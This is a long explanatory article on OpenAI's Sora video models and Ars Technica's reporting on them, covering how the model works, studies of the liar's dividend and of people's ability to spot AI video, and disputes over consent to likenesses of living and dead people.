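# Ars Technica's coverage of AI video, from Sora to Sora 2

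## February 2024: Sora is shown to the public

Sora was a text-to-video model, an AI system that generates a video clip from a written description. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, previewed it on 15 February 2024 and opened it to paying customers that December. OpenAI released a second version with its own social app in September 2025 and shut the whole product down during 2026. Sora gave journalists more reason to ask how far anyone can still take a video as evidence that something happened.

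Ars Technica covered Sora from the first week. Ken Fisher and Jon Stokes founded the technology news site in 1998, and the magazine publisher Condé Nast has owned it since 2008. Benj Edwards wrote both of its documented Sora reports from February 2024. He covered AI and the history of technology for the site until early 2026, when it dismissed him over fabricated quotations in an unrelated story, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026). The descriptions of Ars's articles here come from other publications' accounts.

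Edwards had worried about fake video well before Sora. In *Fake video threatens to rewrite history. Here's how to protect it*, an essay for the business magazine Fast Company, Edwards (2020) imagined a Facebook feed in 2030 showing a doctored interview, with 500,000 likes, in which Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin confess that they never reached the moon. He expected amateurs with a desktop PC to make fakes good enough to fool both people and detection software. He called the result "post-history", a record so full of fabrication that it becomes meaningless. His two conditions, fakes that beat detection and tools anyone can use, are fair standards for judging what OpenAI showed four years later.

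OpenAI introduced Sora with a set of finished clips. Its launch page, *Sora*, promised videos of up to a minute from a short prompt. In one sample, a woman in sunglasses walks down a neon-lit Tokyo street. In another, two pirate ships fight inside a cup of coffee, and a third looks like historical footage of the California gold rush. The clips were silent, and *Generated Video Gets Real(er)*, a write-up from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, recommended watching them with soundtracks from another company's AI.

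A minute was long for an AI-generated video. Developers of earlier systems often trimmed their training videos to something like four seconds at 256 by 256 pixels. Sora could produce widescreen video at 1920 by 1080, with about 32 times as many pixels in each frame. Jeong Joon Park, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, had said seven months earlier that photorealistic video from text alone was far off. He said in Scientific American's *Everything to Know about OpenAI's New Text-to-Video Generator, Sora* that Sora "completely exceeded my expectations".

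### How Sora made a clip

*Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), a technical report OpenAI released the same day, gives the fullest account of the method. Sora was a diffusion transformer, a model that starts with random noise and uses a transformer to remove the noise step by step, producing an image or video. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, takes in a long list of small pieces of data and relates each piece to the others.

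Raw video is bulky and repetitive, since one frame looks much like the next. OpenAI trained one network to compress video, in both space and time, into a much smaller grid of numbers called a latent representation. It trained a second network, the decoder, to turn such a grid back into pixels. All the steps between compression and decoding operate on this smaller grid.

The software then cuts the grid into "spacetime patches", blocks that each cover a small area of the picture for a short time. Sora uses these patches as a language model uses tokens, which are fragments of words.

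The numbers in this example are illustrative because OpenAI never published the real ones. A four-second clip at 24 frames per second, with frames 640 pixels wide and 384 high, has 96 frames and about 23.6 million pixels. If the first network shrinks width and height eightfold and time fourfold, the clip becomes a grid 80 cells wide, 48 cells high and 24 time steps long. Cutting this grid into patches two cells wide, two cells high and one time step long gives 40 × 24 × 24 = 23,040 patches. Each patch represents 16 by 16 pixels over a sixth of a second.

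The same scheme works for still images, which are treated as one-frame clips and come to 960 patches in this example. Turning the frame on its side to suit a phone changes the shape of the grid but not the number of patches, so a single model can learn from and produce both formats. Longer clips take much more computation. A full minute would need 345,600 patches, fifteen times as many as the example clip, and because a standard transformer compares every patch with every other, it would make 225 times as many comparisons.

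During training, the transformer receives a caption and patches from real videos with random noise added, and has to predict the clean originals. To make a new clip, the software fills a grid of the desired size with noise and runs the transformer over it many times, using the user's prompt to guide the result. The decoder then turns the cleaned grid into a video. Sora handles many frames together instead of one after another, and OpenAI credited this for the model's ability to keep a subject the same even when it temporarily goes out of view.

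All of this depends on good captions, and people rarely describe their own videos in much detail. OpenAI therefore used recaptioning, as it had for its image generator DALL·E 3. It trained a separate model to write long, specific descriptions and ran it on every video in the training set. A clip labelled "dog at beach" might, for example, be relabelled as a wet brown spaniel running left to right along the surf at dusk, which gives the video model far more words to connect with the images. When a user typed a short prompt, one of OpenAI's GPT language models expanded it into a similarly long caption before passing it to Sora.

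Park told Scientific American that Sora's algorithm was "almost identical to existing methods", only scaled up, and Ruslan Salakhutdinov of Carnegie Mellon University called it "a brute-force approach". If they were right, any company with enough data and computing power could build a similar model, and several soon did.

OpenAI did not disclose how much data it used to train Sora, or whose. The technical report leaves out the details of the model and its implementation, and *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* also noted the lack of any quantitative results or comparisons with earlier systems. A spokeswoman would say only that the training data came "from content we've licensed, and publicly available content". Gulf News' *Sora, OpenAI's spectacular new video tool, has taken the world by storm* contrasted this reply with Meta's disclosure in 2022 that its own text-to-video model learned from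 10.7 million Shutterstock videos and 3.3 million from YouTube. Publicly available content can still be under copyright. The technology journalist Brian Merchant found a Sora clip of a crested blue bird that closely resembled an existing video, which OpenAI had probably used for training.

### "OpenAI collapses media reality"

Edwards's first report appeared on 16 February, the day after the preview, under the headline "OpenAI collapses media reality with Sora, a photorealistic AI video generator". Later writers have cited the article for its explanation of the method. The headline is a much bigger claim than any in a technical explanation, and enough public information was already available that week to check it.

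OpenAI let only two groups make videos with Sora: "red teamers", the outside experts it asked to look for harmful uses, and a number of artists, designers and filmmakers. Edwards's 2020 scenario required a tool that anyone could run at home, and Sora was far from that.

OpenAI itself disclosed many of Sora's mistakes. On the launch page, it warned that Sora might get the physics of a complex scene wrong, fail at cause and effect, or mix up left and right. For example, a person might bite into a cookie without leaving a bite mark. In the technical report, OpenAI added that glass did not shatter properly and that objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. But the same report lists among Sora's successes a man who leaves bite marks in a burger, so the model could probably render them only some of the time.

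The two documents also differ, more importantly, on how reliably Sora keeps a subject the same when it passes briefly out of view. OpenAI wrote on the launch page that it had "solved" this problem, but wrote in the technical report that Sora succeeds "often, though not always". Outside viewers found many errors that support the more cautious claim. In the Tokyo clip, Scientific American noticed a necklace that comes and goes and a leather jacket that grows longer between shots. In other samples, people vanish or multiply.

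OpenAI had also chosen which clips to publish. Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review called them impressive but warned on the day of the preview that the company had probably cherry-picked them and that they might not represent Sora's usual output. Robison (2024), in *OpenAI just shifted the generative AI battle to Hollywood*, made the same point that afternoon, describing "a limited, hand-picked exhibit of the technology's best work". A model that gets one clip in twenty right will produce about fifty good ones in a thousand attempts, and OpenAI had released a few dozen.

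Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to answer this charge. He invited strangers on X to suggest prompts, the more outlandish the better, and posted the resulting clips, as Fortune (2024) reported. This was some evidence in Sora's favor, since OpenAI could not have prepared those clips in advance. But its own staff still ran the model, and outsiders could not tell how many attempts each clip had taken. OpenAI also said that the clips on its launch page came straight from Sora "without modification", but unedited clips could still have been hand-picked.

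The best evidence for the headline is that Sora's videos were hard to identify as AI-generated. Siwei Lyu, who works on digital forensics at the University at Buffalo, ran some existing detection programs on them and found the programs only slightly better than chance. The Conversation's *What is Sora?* conceded that it was often hard to tell at first glance that the clips came from an AI. OpenAI had not yet attached C2PA metadata, an industry-standard form of signed information about a file's origin, but planned to do so if it put Sora into a product.

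*Sora is Incredible and Scary* (2024), a study of comments about the model, suggests that the public was divided. Some commenters thought the line between reality and simulation was already blurring, while others pointed to the model's mistakes in depicting physics.

By the conditions Edwards set in 2020, the fakes were well on the way to beating detection software, but a careful human viewer could still catch many of them, and almost nobody had access to the tool. The word "collapses" was premature on 16 February 2024, but it holds up better as a forecast. Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered media that show a real person doing or saying what they did not) at the University of California, Berkeley, expected the visible flaws to become rarer and harder to spot, as they had with still images. He also saw a real change in what a forger needs, because fake video had until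 then required genuine footage and could now be made from a text prompt.

Irene Pasquetto, who researches misinformation at the University of Maryland, doubted that Sora posed a new problem. She told Scientific American that a real recording with a false caption can already start a conspiracy theory, and that overstating the danger feeds the hype that AI companies profit from. Her point about captions is surely correct, but it does not refute Farid's, because a text-to-video model lets a liar make a video that fits the lie instead of having to find a real one.

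### Tyler Perry's studio

Edwards's second report, on 23 February, ran under the headline "Tyler Perry puts $800 million studio expansion on hold because of OpenAI's Sora". Perry, a filmmaker and actor, owns a 330-acre studio complex in Atlanta with a dozen soundstages, and the expansion would have added twelve more. He had told the Hollywood Reporter the day before that the whole plan was "currently and indefinitely on hold because of Sora". *OpenAI's latest tool prompts TV and movie mogul to halt $800M studio* (Mollman, 2024) quotes the interview at length.

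Filmmakers use soundstages to build sets, and Perry thought they might soon not need sets or travel. If he wanted snow in Colorado or a scene on the moon, he said, "it's text". He thought a television pilot that then cost $15 million or $35 million might be made for a fraction of that, and that companies would choose the cheaper option. He expected this to affect actors, grips, electricians, drivers, sound crews and editors, many of whom he had trained himself, and he wanted regulation to protect them. "If not," he said, "I just don't see how we survive." TheWrap's *Tyler Perry Halts $800 Million Expansion of Atlanta Studio* reported that, in the same interview, he said he had used AI himself on two recent projects, which spared him hours in ageing makeup.

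The headline's "because of" matches what Perry said, but it may not be the whole explanation, and his word is the only evidence for it. *AI Halts Tyler Perry's $800M Expansion of Atlanta Studio* (2024), from the property outlet The Real Deal, named AI as his obstacle and did not suggest that he had trouble with money. It did mention that high interest rates and tough lending standards had been holding up other developers' projects for the past year. With or without Sora, an $800 million building plan would have looked less attractive in early 2024 than a few years before.

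Perry did not quickly resume the soundstage expansion. In July 2025, a filing described an entertainment district near the studio that would require demolishing nine buildings. *Fresh plans emerge for entertainment district near Tyler Perry Studios* (Wenk, 2025) still described the expansion as paused by Perry the year before.

Steven Levy drew a different conclusion from the preview than Perry did. Writing in Wired, another Condé Nast title, he thought it would be "a very long time, if ever" before text-to-video threatened real filmmaking. Both men had little evidence. Perry was reacting to demonstrations, more than nine months before OpenAI put Sora on sale. The demonstrations couldn't show whether the model could produce the same actor in the same room for ninety minutes, or change one detail of a shot when the director asked, and a studio needs to know both.

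## March 2024 to September 2025: rival models and doubt about real video

For most of 2024 OpenAI let only testers and invited artists use Sora, and other companies released their models to the public first. Luma Labs, a San Francisco company, released its text-to-video model Dream Machine on 12 June 2024, and anyone could sign up and make clips for free. The clips lasted five seconds, compared with the minute OpenAI had advertised for Sora, and Luma warned that the model had trouble with text and motion. Within a week people were using it to animate still pictures, among them the "distracted boyfriend" meme and *Girl with a Pearl Earring*. Edwards had worried in a 2020 essay about tools that anyone can use, and Dream Machine was one, though its output still fell short.

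Sora reached paying customers in December 2024, so outsiders could test it with their own prompts instead of judging it by clips OpenAI had picked. By then it had rivals. Quartz's *AI video gets real* credited Meta's Movie Gen with keeping characters more consistent over longer clips, and Google's Veo 2 with improving on both. Sora and Veo 2 still made silent clips.

In May 2025 Google announced Veo 3, which generated dialogue, background noise and sound effects in time with the picture. Speech matters to forgers because most damaging recordings do harm through what someone says in them. Quartz found that the model had trouble with consistency and often failed to follow prompts at all, and the technology site 404 Media noticed within days that it kept repeating the same dad joke.

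### Will Smith eating spaghetti

The best-known comparison between these models is a joke test in which people ask each one for a video of the actor Will Smith eating spaghetti. The original clip, made with an early model called ModelScope, went viral on Reddit in March 2023. In it, Smith's features slide around his face and his hands mangle the noodles in impossible ways. Smith posted a parody in February 2024, and people began trying the same prompt on each new model. Veo 3's version shows a convincing Smith smoothly twirling his pasta, but in the new soundtrack the spaghetti crunches like potato chips. A Forbes headline in May 2025 declared that Google's AI had passed the test. In February 2026, when TikTok's owner ByteDance released Seedance 2.0, Forbes announced that AI had "nailed" the test.

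The clips, watched in order, show that the technology improved enormously in three years. They are much weaker evidence of how good any one model is in general. The test has no agreed pass mark, so one model could pass in 2025 and still leave room for another to do better in 2026. Each clip also starts from fresh random noise, so the same prompt gives a different result every time. People tend to post the results they like, as OpenAI probably did when it first showed Sora.

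The prompt's fame is also a problem, because developers who collected web video after 2023 may well have collected other people's spaghetti clips, including Smith's parody. A model can do well on a scene it trained on without doing well on others. A model will also fail the test if its developer blocks recognizable people. And a finished clip doesn't show which inputs were used to make it. When a Seedance 2.0 clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt went viral, the software developer Aron Peterson asked whether it had been made from text alone, because ByteDance's own examples included a reference video of stuntmen fighting in front of a green screen.

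### Deep doubt and the liar's dividend

In September 2024 Edwards turned from convincing fakes to people's distrust of real footage, which he called "deep doubt". According to The Hustle's *What's the 'deep doubt' era?*, he built the idea on the "liar's dividend", law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron's term for the advantage a liar gains when the existence of fakes makes real evidence easier to deny. He advised relying on credible sources and looking for context, such as other reports, images or camera angles that support the claim.

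*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), an article about the International Criminal Court, describes how the dividend might work at a trial. A commander shown a video of himself giving an unlawful order says that someone cloned the audio. He benefits even if the judges don't believe him, presumably because the prosecution has to spend time and call expert witnesses to prove that the recording is real.

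*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments that tested whether the tactic works on the public. The experiments ran between February 2021 and November 2022 with 15,287 American adults. The researchers told each participant about a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some watched the footage, and others read a text version based on its transcript. The politician then either made no response or called the story fake, in words the researchers had written. One version of the denial played on how hard it has become to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents. Participants then rated how far they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

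Two of the experiments compared text with video directly. The table shows the change in support, in standard deviations, relative to a politician who stayed silent. Political psychologists consider 0.1 small and 0.2 medium.

| Experiment | Form of the scandal | Denial stressing uncertainty | Denial blaming opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Text | +0.19 | +0.15 |
| February 2021 | Video | No significant change | No significant change |
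| November 2022 | Text | +0.24 | +0.21 |
| November 2022 | Video | No significant change | +0.14 |

Falsely calling a written report misinformation, then, helps a politician. In the February 2021 experiment, about 44 percent of those who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician. When the politician falsely claimed the story was misinformation, that fell to between 32 and 34 percent. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat less opposed. The same tactic failed against video in three cases out of four. This fits poorly with the idea of deep doubt, because Chesney and Citron came up with the liar's dividend while worrying about fake video in particular.

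In another of the experiments, which used only text, Schiff and colleagues compared a claim of misinformation with an apology and with a plain denial. The claim worked better than the apology, but its advantage over the plain denial was too small to distinguish from chance. Politicians were denying things long before AI, so some of what looks like a new dividend may be the old benefit of denial. The false claims also didn't lower people's trust in the media compared with silence, though that trust was already so low (between 23 and 33 percent) that it had little room to fall. The same researchers have also found that fact-checking can eliminate the liar's gain, which supports Edwards's advice about corroboration.

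All five experiments came before the Sora preview, so they show that this kind of lie generally failed against video when convincing fakes were rare, but not whether it still does. In February 2021, 22 percent of participants had never heard of deepfakes. By November 2022 the figure was 8 percent, and in that later experiment one of the denials worked against video. Growing familiarity with fakes could explain the change, but so could the midterm elections held that month, which might have made people quicker to support their own side.

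### Telling AI video from real footage

Deep doubt is also a claim about ordinary viewers, who may doubt real video even when nobody falsely calls it fake. Newer evidence comes from *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which tested 973 American adults in November 2025. Each watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them real and half made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or the image and video generator Midjourney. They correctly identified clips as real or AI-generated 62.5 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. They did about equally well on real clips (63.5 percent) and AI-generated ones (61.5 percent).

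On average, participants predicted their own scores almost exactly, but the weakest overestimated themselves and the strongest underestimated themselves. The weakest quarter expected to get 59 percent right and got 45, worse than a coin toss. The strongest quarter expected 64 percent and got 82. Participants also ranked themselves about 13 percentile points too high relative to others. Those who were more confident in their verdicts than their accuracy justified were more willing to share a clip, but only if they thought it was real. In a Verasight survey of 1,000 American adults the same month, *AI-generated video detection inspires confidence in seven-in-ten Americans*, 71 percent were at least somewhat confident that they could recognize AI video.

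A smaller experiment suggests that detection depends strongly on the type of clip. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) showed 36 silent clips to 87 people, who were right 60 percent of the time. They identified 79 percent of the clips that a model had animated from a still image, but only 43 percent of those that Veo 3 had made from text. There were only six Veo 3 clips, so one or two unusually convincing ones could have lowered that figure a lot. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people had scored 75.3 percent on a set made largely with other tools, and found clips from Veo 2 among the harder ones. The three experiments used different clips, so their scores are not directly comparable, but the decline is what one would expect as the models improve.

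These tests could overstate or understate how often AI video fools people. Xue and colleagues and Sarfraz and colleagues both picked realistic AI clips, which are harder to spot than whatever turns up in a feed. But they also told people to look for fakes, which someone scrolling on a phone is unlikely to do. Removing the sound took away a possible clue, such as pasta crunching, but also any realism a good soundtrack adds.

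The errors most relevant to deep doubt are those viewers make on real footage. Participants in the 2025 test by Xue and colleagues called more than a third of the real clips AI-generated. If 50 of every 1,000 clips in a feed were AI-generated and viewers judged them as those participants did, they would correctly flag about 31 AI clips and wrongly flag about 347 real ones, so more than nine in ten of their accusations would be false. Real viewers are probably less suspicious than that, but as long as most video is genuine, even a low error rate on real clips can produce many false accusations. Nature footage seems especially vulnerable. Sarfraz and colleagues found that viewers accepted real clips of natural environments as real only 48 percent of the time.

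*Seeing Is Not Believing*, an MIT Media Lab experiment with 100 people, comes closest to testing Edwards's idea directly. One group watched AI-generated videos and the other watched human-made ones, then both watched more human-made videos. The group that started with AI videos doubted the later, real ones more and felt less sure of their judgments, even though the researchers had clearly labelled the AI videos. This is good evidence that exposure alone can produce deep doubt, at least briefly.

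People do not always lean toward suspicion. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* reports that paid online workers, judging 96 clips from two deepfake collections, rarely called an authentic video manipulated and missed many of the manipulations. Xue's participants did not lean either way overall. How much people doubt probably depends on what they have just watched and what they expect to find. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) tracked the eyes of 40 people and found that their gaze varied with whether they believed a video was real, but not with whether it was real.

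### Trusting whoever shows the clip

If viewers are right only about three times in five, looking more closely at a video won't settle many arguments about whether it is real. In *AI video just took a startling leap in realism. Are we doomed?*, his May 2025 article on Veo 3, Edwards argued that when anyone can make a realistic video of anything for $1.50, "the credibility of the source becomes ..." "Anything" was too strong, since the best models had safeguards against depicting recognizable people, and $1.50 was too low for users who needed several attempts. But five attempts would still cost only $7.50, which is low enough for his argument to hold.

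The philosopher Regina Rini had reached almost the same point five years earlier and thought it a disaster. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), she argued that recordings help keep people honest when they tell one another what happened. Sometimes a recording exposes a lie, as when the White House tapes showed that Richard Nixon had ordered the CIA to interfere in the Watergate inquiry. More often, she thought, people describe a public event carefully because they know somebody may have filmed it. Both effects depend on people trusting a recording more than a person's word. She feared that once the public had watched a few famous recordings plausibly dismissed as deepfakes, a recording would become only as reliable as its creator's reputation.

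That is very close to what Edwards recommends. But if people believe a recording because they trust its source, the recording can no longer do much to correct a trusted source. If a police department says a man attacked an officer and a stranger's phone video shows he didn't, a rule of trusting the more credible source may well favor the department. Rini's argument also raises a problem for Edwards's earlier advice to look for other camera angles. She pointed out that a second recording used to be strong support for a disputed first one, but that a forger with the right software can supply the second as well. Corroboration still helps, but it has to come from people independent of whoever posted the original.

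Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, replied that recordings never had the independent authority Rini gives them. On his account, people can trust photographs and film because the professions that produce them have norms against faking and punish those who break them. Fakes were common where those norms were weak. After the Paris Commune of 1871, Eugène Appert sold staged montages of the communards' supposed atrocities, with dates and names. Film-makers recreated naval battles of the Spanish-American War with toy boats. In 1869 a New York newspaper asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Things improved when journalists turned "fake" from a neutral word for a technique into an insult, and news photographers built a professional identity around not faking. Starling Lab (2026) makes a similar point about the courts, which have dealt with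 faked double exposures since the 1860s.

Habgood-Coote has the stronger historical argument, and it makes a sudden collapse of all trust in video look unlikely. He accepts that deepfakes make an existing problem gradually worse. But his claim that most deepfakes were "superbly janky", and that good ones took skill, large sets of images and a lot of computing power, was fair in early 2023 and wrong by the time of Veo 3. His remedy also works best on people with a reputation to lose. A newspaper can sack a photographer who fakes a picture, but it has no such power over an anonymous account. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, likewise favors better institutions over digital tools as the safeguard.

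This assumes that people will judge sources by their reliability. The blogger Nicolas Hoizey, who quoted Edwards's passage with approval, doubted that everyone bothers to check a source that flatters them. Evidence from Sudan's civil war supports his doubt. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined how people replied to AI deepfakes on social media and found that only 10.3 percent of comments mentioned the use of AI. People generally distrusted the posts, but mostly because the accompanying story clashed with their politics. Some thought the fake footage was real and argued with the caption.

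## September 2025 to September 2026: the Sora 2 app and consent to use a person's likeness

On 30 September 2025 OpenAI released Sora, an app whose main attraction was putting recognizable people into AI video clips, something developers of the leading video models had mostly tried to prevent. The app ran on a new model, Sora 2, which could generate speech and sound effects, as Google's Veo 3 already could. Users scrolled through a feed of short AI clips, much like TikTok's, and could "remix" one another's work. At first the app was free, ran only on Apple devices and was available only by invitation in the United States and Canada. Users still downloaded it a million times in less than five days, according to *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma*, a post from a law journal at the University of North Carolina.

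### How a cameo worked

OpenAI built the app around the cameo, a reusable likeness made from a person's recorded face and voice, with settings that control who may use it. A cameo video is a deepfake whose subject has agreed to appear. The celebrity-video company Cameo sued OpenAI over the word, as eWeek's *OpenAI Brings Character Cameos to Sora* reported. OpenAI later renamed the feature "characters".

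To make a cameo, a user filmed their face from several angles and recorded themselves speaking while following a series of instructions from the app. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) described the instructions as a guard against impersonation. Someone who held up an old celebrity interview to the camera would presumably fail, because the celebrity wouldn't follow the instructions. OpenAI explained in its launch announcement, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), that this one recording both verified the user's identity and captured their likeness.

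The user then decided who could put that likeness in a video. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) listed the choices as only the user, the user's friends or any Sora user. Engadget's *OpenAI's character cameos will let you put pets and original personas* reported that when OpenAI later added cameos for pets and invented characters, the options were "Only me", "People I approve", "Mutuals" and "Everyone".

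If a woman gives her friends access to her likeness, one of them can type a prompt that puts her on a camel in a supermarket. OpenAI's software checks the prompt, generates the clip, and then scans the frames and a transcript of the speech for anything its rules forbid. The woman can see the clip even if her friend leaves it as a draft, and she can delete it, report it or withdraw her friend's access. OpenAI said in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) that this put people in control of their likeness "end-to-end".

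That was an exaggeration. Axios reported that cameo owners would get a notification and could approve a video, but OpenAI's documents describe only reviewing and deleting existing videos. Users could also download clips, so if the friend had already posted the camel video on another site, that copy would remain even if the woman deleted the video from Sora.

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), a safety document released with the model, reports a test of the model's filters. OpenAI ran thousands of prompts written to provoke forbidden output through a version of the model that did not refuse requests, and measured what the filters caught. The filters blocked 98.4 percent of the sexual videos that used a real person's likeness, and correctly let through 97.6 percent of the harmless ones. This is a good result for a single attempt, but about one attempt in 60 to make such a sexual video would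 still succeed, and a determined user can make many attempts.

### Permission for everyone

Willison (2025), in *Sora might have a 'pervert' problem on its hands*, quotes the journalist Katie Notopoulos, who had turned on the setting that let anyone use her cameo. She found that a stranger had made a video in which she appeared pregnant. The stranger's profile had many videos of women with big, pregnant bellies, and she realized that she was looking at fetish content.

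The system could have produced this video while working as designed. Notopoulos had proved who she was and had given everyone permission to use her likeness. The stranger did not need to trick a filter, because a video of a pregnant woman is usually innocent. Notopoulos recognized the fetish from the rest of the stranger's account.

Willison, a software developer, called the problem intractable because there are too many fetishes for any classifier to learn. He is probably right about software that judges one clip at a time. A moderator looking at the whole account could have seen the pattern as easily as Notopoulos did, but only after the stranger had made the videos. OpenAI said in its system card that it combined automation with human review to detect such patterns.

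Notopoulos chose "everyone", which let anyone use her face without specifying what they could do with it. The owner of an open cameo agrees to appear in videos before their scripts are written, whereas an actor normally reads the script before taking a part.

Some people were happy with that bargain. Sam Altman opened his cameo to everyone, and PetaPixel's *People Are Making AI Videos of Sam Altman Stealing Content* (2025) collected users' videos of him stealing computer chips. The boxer and internet celebrity Jake Paul did the same and soon appeared in generated videos shoplifting from Taco Bell and holding up a 7-Eleven. He jokingly threatened to sue, then announced the next day that he was an OpenAI investor and that videos of him had drawn more than a billion views in six days. Both men stood to gain from the attention, but Scientific American's *Jake Paul's Sora Stunt Previews Risks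 and Rewards of a Deepfake Marketplace* warned that other people could consent to duplication and still suffer harm from a malicious prompt or selective editing.

On 5 October Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, announced new controls for people who wanted to open their cameos to everyone "but retain control over how they're used" (Creative Bloq reproduced his post). Owners could now write instructions for their likeness. They could keep it out of political videos or ban particular words, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI brings more control to Sora*. They could also set its style, and OpenAI's example was a person who always wears a fedora.

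The new controls were a real improvement because they let people set conditions on the content their likeness could appear in. But people had to anticipate the uses they wanted to forbid. Anyone can guess that a stranger might make them endorse a politician, but few would think to rule out depictions of pregnancy. Willison posted Notopoulos's story three weeks after the controls arrived. Letting people list permitted uses and forbidding everything else would have protected them better, though it would also have made the app much less fun.

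### The dead

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI barred videos of living public figures without their consent but allowed "historical figures". The app had no opt-in for dead people, since they cannot record a cameo. Users made videos showing the rapper Tupac Shakur alive in Cuba. Other videos showed Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and speeding away from police, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025).

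So many people made AI videos of the late actor Robin Williams that his daughter Zelda publicly asked them to stop sending them to her. She accused them of making "disgusting, over-processed hotdogs out of the lives of human beings". Ars Technica covered her appeal and, according to The Week's *Sora 2 and the fear of an AI video future*, placed it within Hollywood's older fear of AI replicas. Part of that fear is that a studio might use a replica instead of hiring an actor. Zelda Williams was objecting instead to what strangers were doing with her father's memory.

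OpenAI replied that there were "strong free speech interests" in letting people depict historical figures. It would let representatives of "recently deceased" public figures ask for their removal, but Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025) noted that it did not explain how recent a death had to be.

OpenAI gave the free-speech argument a single phrase, but it deserves more. Playwrights, satirists and film-makers routinely portray the dead without asking their families. If heirs had a veto, a dictator's grandchildren could block an unflattering film. *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* observes that the First Amendment governs state action, so it did not oblige OpenAI, a private company, to generate anything. OpenAI could still argue that a tool for making films should give its users the freedom film-makers have always had.

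But a Sora clip, unlike a play, can pass for footage. Many of the disputed clips also had little to do with history or satire. One showed King making monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*. His daughter Bernice called the use of his image "demeaning", Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*. Ilyasah Shabazz, whose father Malcolm X appeared in another clip wrestling King, asked why developers weren't showing the care "that they'd want for their own families".

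On 16 October OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had paused videos of him. OpenAI repeated its point about free speech but added that public figures and their families "should ultimately have control" over the use of their likeness, and that other estates could ask for the same treatment. This went well beyond its earlier offer, since King died in 1968 and was not recently deceased.

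Even so, users could still depict a dead person until somebody complained. Families first had to learn about the videos, on an app they might not have been able to join, and a dead person without an organized estate had nobody to object on their behalf. Legal protection also varied by state. In California, a public figure's heirs own the rights to the person's likeness for 70 years after death, but some states have no such right of publicity even for the living, as *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a post from the University of Miami's law review, points out.

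### Bryan Cranston

OpenAI's rules should have protected Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, because he was alive and had not given permission. Users still made videos of him in the app's first weeks, and he took the matter to the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October OpenAI issued a joint statement with Cranston, the union, two large talent agencies and the agencies' trade association. The company expressed regret for what it called unintentional generations, according to *Bryan Cranston, SAG-AFTRA and OpenAI address AI likeness issue in Sora 2*. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* reported that OpenAI had also strengthened its guardrails and would answer complaints "expeditiously".

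MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* (2025) described the opt-in policy as newly announced. The policy already existed, as TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* made clear, but OpenAI's software had failed to enforce it. Outsiders had no good way to judge whether the stronger guardrails fixed this, because OpenAI's system card gave figures for nudity, violence and extremism but not for how often the filters blocked videos of people who had not opted in.

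The same groups supported a federal bill, the NO FAKES Act, similar to a California law that requires performers' consent for digital replicas. A law would matter most to people without Cranston's connections. Even the entertainment industry could not keep up with the app. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's national executive director, said it wasn't feasible for rights holders to find every use of their material.

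Private people were probably safer than actors at first. A model can generate a film star from a name or description because he appears in its training videos, which usually don't include private people. A photograph would supply the missing likeness, but at launch OpenAI did not let users upload pictures of people.

OpenAI later relaxed this rule. It let users animate photos of family and friends if they attested that everyone pictured had consented, according to a company safety note that Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* dates to 23 March 2026. OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos than to cameos, but the people pictured no longer had to record anything, prove who they were or know about the video.

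### Copyrighted characters

OpenAI began with the opposite default for cartoon characters, letting users generate them unless the copyright owner opted out. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2's New Guardrails* described earlier videos of SpongeBob SquarePants in a Nazi uniform and Altman throwing Pikachus on a grill. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, complained that infringing videos had "proliferated" on Sora and across social media.

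Under an opt-out rule, every owner of a character has to discover the app, make a request and check that it worked, and users can keep making videos in the meantime. An opt-in rule would have required OpenAI to get permission first. OpenAI evidently knew how to build an opt-in, since it had just built one for faces. Leaving SpongeBob available until his owners objected was a commercial choice, and it gave the new app famous characters when it most needed attention.

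The choice lasted only days before Altman promised rights holders more control and a share of Sora's revenue. About a week after launch, users were complaining that the app rejected almost everything they typed. Creative Bloq found few people who believed the controversy had surprised OpenAI, and reported that users were already getting around the new controls.

On 11 December 2025, Disney announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license more than 200 of its characters for use in Sora over three years. The next day, unions representing actors, writers and animators wrote to Disney with their concerns.

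### What Sora's users thought of the rules

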